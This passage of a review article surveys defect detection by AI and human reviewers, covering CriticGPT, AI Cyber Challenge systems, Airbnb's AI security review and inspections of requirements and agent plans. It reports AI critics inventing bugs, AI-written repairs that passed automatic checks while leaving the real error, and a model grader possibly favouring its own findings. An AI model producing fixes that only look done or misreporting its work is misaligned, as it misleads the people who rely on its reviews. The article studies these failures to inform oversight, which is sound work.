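In other reviews, the contractor started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. These pairs caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. They raised fewer false alarms and trivial objections than CriticGPT, but more than people working without it. The contractors therefore helped mainly by filtering the model's comments.

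False alarms result partly from trying to find more bugs. Critiques that contained more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. OpenAI's method generated 28 critiques of each program and picked one using a score that could favor longer critiques. When the score favored length more strongly, the chosen critiques were more thorough but contained more false claims. The researchers didn't know which balance between the two would help people most.

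The programs were short, and CriticGPT could not look through other files. In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming-contest problem was correct, without running either. An early critic model gave them no significant help. Mhatre, Nader and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* that three models did well on short teaching examples but less well on code from large projects.

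### Fixed rules against a model reviewer

A general-purpose AI reviewer can do much worse than simple, fixed rules. Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, tested both on medical research papers that an AI system had written, along with the papers' analysis code and reference lists. They planted 27 defects, one at a time. The rules caught all 27, and a language model given one general prompt caught 11.

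This comparison strongly favours the rules. The researchers wrote them to catch known kinds of error and then planted errors of those kinds. A perfect score shows that the rules work as intended, but not what share of defects they would find in a new paper. The model also read only the paper's text, while some of the defects were in other files.

| Where or what the defects were | Planted | Found by rules | Found by the model |
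|---|---|---|---|
| Style conventions | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Analysis code | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Reference file | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| **Total** | **27** | **27** | **11** |

One of the style conventions limited the number of dashes, and a reviewer had no reason to treat extra dashes as an error. Excluding the defects in style, code and reference files, the model found 9 of the remaining 11. That figure is uncertain because it comes from one attempt with one prompt, and several of the 27 defects were the same change made to different papers.

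Rules are still useful where they apply, because a program can find a duplicated reference instantly and give the same answer every time. Nam and colleagues recommend using rules wherever a lookup or calculation settles the question, and reserving people or models for questions of interpretation, such as whether a conclusion goes further than the study allows.

### Defects that had already escaped

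Planting a defect in code can test whether an AI reviewer finds it, but not whether the code's usual reviewers would have missed it. The final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025 provided some evidence on both questions. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had seven teams' AI systems search real open-source programs for vulnerabilities without human help.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results. The scored programs contained 63 known vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had planted. To get credit for finding one, a system had to supply an input that made the program fail, for example by crashing.

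Some of these vulnerabilities could be found without AI. Under good conditions, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 by fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watches for failures. The teams' systems together found 22 of the other 29, and six of the systems each found 7 to 16. The researchers credit this largely to language models, which could work out the complicated inputs that some vulnerabilities required. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks where the system examined a particular change, much as a code reviewer does.

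The systems also missed vulnerabilities that ordinary fuzzing could find, often for mundane reasons. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably made two of the systems stop working. The competition's scores therefore understate what the underlying methods could do.

No human reviewers took part, so we can't tell from the 63 known vulnerabilities what people would have missed. But the systems also found 25 vulnerabilities that nobody had known about, in ten of the projects, and every team found at least one.

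Discoveries like these mean that older detection rates based only on the defects known at the time, such as Fagan's 82 percent, were probably too high. Rates from seeded experiments are less affected, because researchers fixed the list of defects in advance.

The 25 discoveries don't show how large the correction should be. They came from a few days of searching, and more defects may remain that neither people nor these systems can find.

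Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri ran two tests of AI models at Airbnb and reported the results as percentages. The vulnerabilities had all reached the company's software before someone reported them, so any earlier review had failed to stop them. In one test, the models reviewed the 40 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. In the other, they searched 49 versions of the code from just before a repair.

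| Model | Found when reviewing the change | Found when searching the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 61% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 71% |
| Opus 4.7 | 18% | 37% |

The sample had only 40 changes, so GPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be from 38 to 67 percent. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each model's findings matched the known vulnerability, and it may have favored its own findings.

Different instructions probably explain part of the difference between the two tests. When reviewing changes, the models had instructions to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm. For 12 of the 40 changes, Opus 4.7 opened no other files and reported nothing. For the search, the models had a list of files to examine and instructions to trace data through the program. An AI reviewer's detection rate therefore depends on its instructions as well as on the model.

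### Do people and AI systems miss the same defects?

To know how much an AI reviewer adds, an organisation needs the reviewer's detection rate for the defects that people miss. If people miss half of all defects and the AI reviewer finds 53 percent of those, 24 percent of all defects remain. If it finds only 18 percent, 41 percent remain.

The AI reviewer's rate for all defects can't answer this question, because the reviewer may find mainly defects that people already catch.

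The Airbnb results suggest that the AI reviewer catches enough of the vulnerabilities people miss to be useful. But the test includes only vulnerabilities that someone eventually found, so the 24 percent figure could be too high.

In the CriticGPT experiment, people who worked with the model caught no more bugs than the model did alone. The experiment's design makes it hard to tell whether they had nothing to add or stopped searching once they had a list of comments to check. They added their own comments less often than they kept or deleted the model's. In a better test, the person and the model would review the code separately, and researchers would compare their lists.

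Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, compared separate lists of problems from a human and an AI reviewer, though on a very small scale. A quality-assurance engineer noted eight problems in five files from AI agent software. The AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed three of them in every attempt: a document that seemed to break off partway through, inconsistent formatting, and placeholders that kept the example code from running. One version of the AI reviewer's instructions asked only for design and security defects, which may explain some of these misses. The AI reviewer also reported dozens of problems that were not on the engineer's list.

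### Does a model overlook its own errors?

Kwon argues that a model reviewing its own work has the same blind spots it had as the author. For example, if a model writes code that wrongly relies on a library function returning its results in order, it may miss the error when it reviews the code. The argument is plausible, but Kwon's experiments didn't test it.

In a direct test, two models would each write some code and then review both sets. Suppose each model finds 40 percent of the defects in its own code and 60 percent of those in the other's. Each model is then worse at finding its own errors, and neither a weak reviewer nor a harder set of defects can explain the pattern.

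The available evidence is less direct. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the experiment started from the same trained model, yet CriticGPT found serious problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless". So closely related models don't seem to miss all the same errors. But CriticGPT was specially trained to find errors, and a model that checks its own code may not have been.

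Asking a different question about the code can also reveal missed bugs. McAleese and colleagues trained other models to judge whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54 percent of the time.

Other results suggest that even models from different companies have blind spots in common. All three models at Airbnb consistently missed four kinds of vulnerability:

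- errors in business rules, and ways to exhaust the system's resources
- known flaws in outside libraries
- responses that include data meant only for internal use
- unsafe input that passes through many services before it does any harm

AI reviewers miss some of these problems because they lack information. The code doesn't show which data is confidential, for example, so a second model wouldn't have that information either. Someone who knows could tell the AI reviewer or check that part personally.

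In other cases, a second model would have helped. GPT-5.5 reported nothing after reading three files that loaded data in a well-known unsafe way, while Sonnet 4.6 reliably found the problem.

Changing only the instructions may help less. In a later test, Kwon gave a smaller and a larger Claude model either one sentence of instructions or a detailed review procedure. The larger model fully identified about 17 percentage points more of the known problems, but the detailed procedure gave no measurable advantage. Both models missed the same three of the 16 problems with either set of instructions.

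### When most reports are wrong

False alarms matter more in ordinary work than planted-defect tests suggest, because most of the code in those tests has a defect, while most ordinary changes may have none.

Suppose an AI reviewer checks 1,000 changes, of which 20 contain a defect. It flags 80 percent of the defective changes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, producing 16 correct reports and 49 false alarms. Only about a quarter of its reports are correct.

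If p is the share of changes with a defect, d the detection rate and f the share of correct changes that the reviewer wrongly flags, then

share of reports that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The same reviewer looks very different as defects become rarer:

| Changes with a defect | Correct reports per 1,000 changes | False alarms per 1,000 changes | Share of reports that are correct |
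|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 0.5% | 4 | about 50 | 7% |

When 2 percent of changes have a defect, finding every defective change would raise the share of reports that are correct only from 25 to 29 percent. Flagging only 1 percent of defect-free changes, instead of 5 percent, would raise that share to about 62 percent.

When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of OpenAI's "flawless" answers, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique and confirmed a serious problem in 24 percent of these cases. Most of the answers weren't code, and some of the other reports may have described real but minor problems.

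That is still better than checking answers at random. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 percent received a similarly poor rating. CriticGPT's reports led people to serious problems about four times as often, although some contractors may have agreed with a critique only because it sounded convincing.

### People as the bottleneck

If each of the 65 reports in the example takes 15 minutes to check, people need about 16 hours to check them all. If they recognise 70 percent of the correct reports and mistake the rest for false alarms, they repair about 11 of the 20 defects. They would repair only 14 even if the AI reviewer had found all 20. With eight hours instead of 16, they could check about half of the original reports and would repair five or six defects.

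Recognising that a reported defect is real can require much of the same understanding as finding it. In Kwon's study, a person reading short excerpts first judged as correct a claim that other parts of a program could alter its table of permissions. After checking the source file, the person saw that those parts had no access to the table and withdrew the judgment. AI graders don't settle such questions reliably either. When two models graded the same 69 findings from Kwon's AI reviewers, one judged 7 to be false and the other judged 14.

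How often developers act on an AI reviewer's comments is a poor measure of its accuracy. A developer may make a harmless but unnecessary change to get an approval, or ignore a correct report because a deadline is close. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments, but they were paid to evaluate them and had no release deadline.

The AI Cyber Challenge reduced this burden by requiring each report to include an input that made the program fail, so a computer could check the report by running the program. This works well for crashes, but the price function from the first section returns 7 instead of 12 without crashing, so someone still has to know that 12 is the right answer.

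Repairs need checking as well. Zhang and colleagues had two AI systems write repairs for the competition's known vulnerabilities. Of the 110 repairs that passed every automatic check, experts judged 46 to be wrong. Some stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of passes, without correcting the error that caused it. Using the AI systems cost about $340 in total, while checking their repairs took two person-weeks.

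AI systems could also sort the reports before people see them. The competition tested this with 13 warnings, 8 correct and 5 false. One team's system judged 10 of the 13 correctly and another's judged 9, while a system that accepted every warning would have scored 8. At that level of accuracy, people would still have to check the warnings.

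## Do the figures hold for plans and specifications?

Reviewers probably find a smaller share of the defects in plans than the figures for code suggest. In experiments with requirements documents, teams of three students found a little over a third of the defects, a smaller share than one person typically finds in a short program. When 248 people checked plans written by an AI agent, those who couldn't edit the plans distrusted the correct ones as often as the flawed ones.

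### Why requirements documents are the closest comparison

A plan is more like a requirements document than like code. Plans and requirements documents are both mostly prose, nobody can run them, and their typical defects are omissions and contradictions.

*The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* (Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi) includes a two-page example of requirements for a program that manages a costume shop. One line requires a list of customers active over the last three years, and another requires a list sorted by the age of the customers' children. A later line limits the program to storing names and addresses, which it deletes after two years. Each line makes sense alone, but the program can't produce either list from the data it keeps.

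The document also omits how the shop enters its initial stock. Reviewers can find an omission in code by comparing the code with its specification, but they may be able to check a specification only against their own idea of what the customer needs.

### Many teams, one document

In *N-Fold inspection* (1990), Martin and Tsai proposed a remedy in which several small teams inspect the same requirements separately and a moderator combines their lists of defects. Schneider, Tsai and Martin tested the method with nine teams and a document containing seeded defects in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (1992).

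According to Kantorowitz and colleagues, the document was a 22-page description of a railway traffic control system, with 99 seeded defects. Each team of three final-year students had six hours to review it. On average, a team found 35 percent of the defects. All nine teams together found 77 defects, or 78 percent, and none of the 27 students found the other 22.

Kantorowitz and colleagues ran similar experiments with the costume shop document and with three pages of requirements for an automatic missile launcher. The last column of the table shows what the independence formula would predict if all defects were equally hard to find.

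| Document and readers | Seeded defects | One team | All teams | Predicted for all teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, final-year students | 99 | 35% | 78% (9 teams) | 98% |
| Costume shop, final-year students | 18 | 39% | 83% (7 teams) | 97% |
| Missile launcher, final-year students | 17 | 36% | 76% (8 teams) | 97% |
| Costume shop, first-year students | 18 | 23% | 62% (8 teams) | 88% |
| Missile launcher, first-year students | 17 | 20% | 59% (7 teams) | 79% |

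The teams found different enough defects for extra teams to be useful. But together they found far fewer defects than predicted, because some were hard for every team to find.

In one experiment with the costume shop document, no defect appeared on all seven teams' lists, and three defects appeared on none. According to the numbered list in the paper's appendix, all three missed defects were omissions, while four of the five defects that at least five teams found were contradictions. Five teams noticed that the document doesn't say what an order contains, but none reported the same gap for invoices. Perhaps they thought their comment about orders covered both.

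A class that had 40 minutes with the costume shop document did about as well as one that had 20. Instructions seem to have mattered more than time. In another experiment, the instructor forgot to tell students to look for missing information and functions, and they found few defects of those kinds. Kantorowitz and colleagues discarded that experiment, so their published rates come from people who knew to look for omissions.

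They also proposed a formula for predicting results. It assumes that a team has a 90 percent chance of finding the easiest defect, and that this chance falls steadily to zero for defects that such readers never find. One team's average detection rate is then

share of defects that such readers can ever find × 0.9 / 2

For final-year students, they put that share at 80 percent, which implies that one team would find 36 percent of the defects, close to the measured rates. The 80 percent is roughly what seven to nine teams found together, so it may be too low. If each team has a 10 percent chance of finding a defect, all seven teams will miss it 48 percent of the time, and the defect will look impossible to find.

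### Compared with code

Single readers in the code experiments found about half of the defects, and Hatton's pairs found 76 percent. In the experiments with final-year students, teams of three found 35 to 39 percent of the defects in requirements. Unguided teams in the experiments on reading methods described earlier also found less than half of the defects on average.

The gap may partly reflect how researchers chose the defects. The railway document had more than four defects per page, and reviewers find a low share of defects when many are subtle, whatever they are reviewing. None of these experiments gave the same people a program and a specification with defects of equal difficulty.

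Kelly, Sherif and Hops reported that inspectors at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory found more defects per page in requirements than in any other kind of document. The researchers' fitted curve gives about 1.7 per page for requirements and 0.3 for code. These figures are counts of defects found, not detection rates, and the comparison isn't entirely fair, since only 41 percent of the inspected code was new and the requirements teams were larger. But if inspectors also find a smaller share of the defects in requirements than in code, the true difference in defects per page is even wider.

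Kantorowitz and colleagues cite old estimates that correcting a defect in requirements costs 10 times as much during coding as during requirements analysis, and 100 to 200 times as much once the program is in use. Similarly, changing a step in a plan takes little work before an agent has acted on it.

### Checking an agent's plan before it runs

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether people take that opportunity. They recruited participants online and gave them six everyday tasks, each with a plan by an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that is now very old. Three plans were correct and three had flaws:

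- **Currency exchange:** The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both in one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it would never make the second exchange.
- **Credit card payment:** The user gave only the last five digits of the card number, and the plan had no step for looking up the rest.
- **Television repair:** The last step didn't match any action available to the agent.

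About half of the participants could edit the plans. Everyone had to say whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The table's distrust column covers the 127 people who couldn't edit. The last two columns cover groups in which the agent then carried out the plan in a simulation without supervision.

| Task | Plan | Distrusted the plan | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
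|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 16% | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 16% | 78% | 66% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 6% | 44% | 36% |
| Alarms | Correct | 5% | 95% | 75% |
| Flights | Correct | 14% | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 19% | 6% | 3% |

The published percentages imply that these 127 people distrusted flawed plans 48 times out of 381 and correct plans just as often, so their answers gave no indication of which plans were flawed.

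This is less damning than it sounds, because the question was about the result. The credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary, so people had reason to distrust it. The clearest case of misplaced trust is the currency exchange plan, which 84 percent of people trusted even though it never worked without editing.

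The flaw in the currency plan was also hard to see from the text. The plan mentioned both exchanges, so someone who compared it with the request would have found nothing missing. To spot the flaw, they had to remember from the tutorial that the agent performed only one action per step. This resembles an interface defect in code, where each part looks right until the reader knows how the other part behaves.

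### Did people's corrections help?

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but only about 12 percent of the 121 ended up with a correct currency exchange. On He and colleagues' five-point scale of plan quality, the currency exchange plan improved on average from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4. The three initially correct plans all got worse, falling from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The television repair plan also got slightly worse.

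Most of the differences in correct results could be due to chance. The exceptions were the currency exchange task, where editing helped, and the alarms task, where it did harm. In code review, a false positive mainly wastes the author's time, because the author can reject it. In this study nobody checked the edits, so a participant who "corrected" a good plan could break it.

Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have removed steps that looked redundant but contained information the agent needed. Deleting a step could fix the television repair plan, but the credit card plan needed an extra step and the currency plan needed a split.

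Supervising the agent as it worked helped somewhat more consistently. For the trip to Japan, people who could approve or change each action got a correct result 23 percent of the time with the unedited plan, compared with 6 percent for the unsupervised agent, but most of them still failed to correct the wrong itinerary.

The participants were ordinary internet users who had about half an hour for six tasks and earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. Professionals checking plans in their own field would probably do better. Newer models write better plans, but that could make the remaining flaws harder to notice.

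### Helping people question a plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI system's work. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before deciding whether to accept a draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions. Another considered how the outcome would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

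The questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing overreliance, and they didn't increase mental effort. A plan for summarising product reviews, for example, might begin by selecting the 50 most recent, which assumes that older reviews have nothing important to add. A reader might not consider that assumption until asked about it.

Doing both exercises appeared to bring no extra benefit and may have been worse. This fits the results for security checklists, where a short instruction about what to look for helped a great deal and a detailed list added little. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so their preferences were a poor guide to what worked.

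The same caution applies to studies of whether people like reviewing plans. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), 24 people used a spreadsheet agent that let them plan the task with it first, which made them feel better about working with the AI. In He and colleagues' study, more than 80 percent of the comments were positive, although the participants had missed most of the flaws.

A reviewer can also understand what an agent did without knowing whether it was right. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) had people check an agent's finished work. Those who saw the work laid out as a workflow recalled 94 percent of its major steps, compared with 78 percent for those who saw only a chat. But the workflow gave little help with an error in a CV's content, because the reader had to question a particular statement rather than a step. A plan has the same limitation, since "check the dates" may be a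 sensible step but doesn't show whether the agent will check them correctly.

### Where the comparison is weak

The rates for requirements depend on three conditions that many AI-written plans don't meet.

Professional reviewers of requirements usually know the subject at least as well as the author. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory chose inspectors from groups with a stake in the document, such as the engineers who would build or test the system. The students who read the railway requirements had no such advantage, which may explain why they missed some defects. People often ask an AI system for a plan because they don't know the subject.

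The researchers in these experiments also had an agreed list of defects, but what counted as a defect was still uncertain. Kantorowitz and colleagues say they seeded 17 defects in the missile launcher document, but their appendix lists 21. One of the defects in the costume shop document was that it didn't mention online help, which is a defect only if the customer wants online help.

Agreement is harder to reach when a plan can be good in several ways. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants edit an agent's plan without using AI, and may correct its reasoning, add missing steps or change the order. Two people could both improve the same plan and end up with different versions.

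Finally, developers can still discover that a requirement was wrong when they design, build and test the software. NASA's programmers raised hundreds of questions about specifications while working from them. An agent may carry out a plan within minutes, leaving less time to notice mistakes, and some of its actions may be irreversible.

| AI-written plan and its reviewer | Reviewer knows the subject | Agreed answers | Chance to test before any harm |
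|---|---|---|---|
| A change to a program, checked by a developer who maintains it | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| A bank payment, checked by the account holder | Knows the goal, perhaps not how the agent works | Yes | Only in a simulation |
| A statistical analysis, checked by a researcher in the field | Usually | Sometimes | Partly, since a wrong analysis can run without errors |
| A legal strategy, checked by a client | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
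| A ten-year business plan, checked by a manager | Partly | Rarely | No |

The detection rates for requirements are a reasonable guide for the first kind of plan, but they may well be too optimistic for a payment or a legal strategy. Experts could disagree about whether a step in the business plan is a mistake, and then nobody can count the defects or calculate a detection rate.
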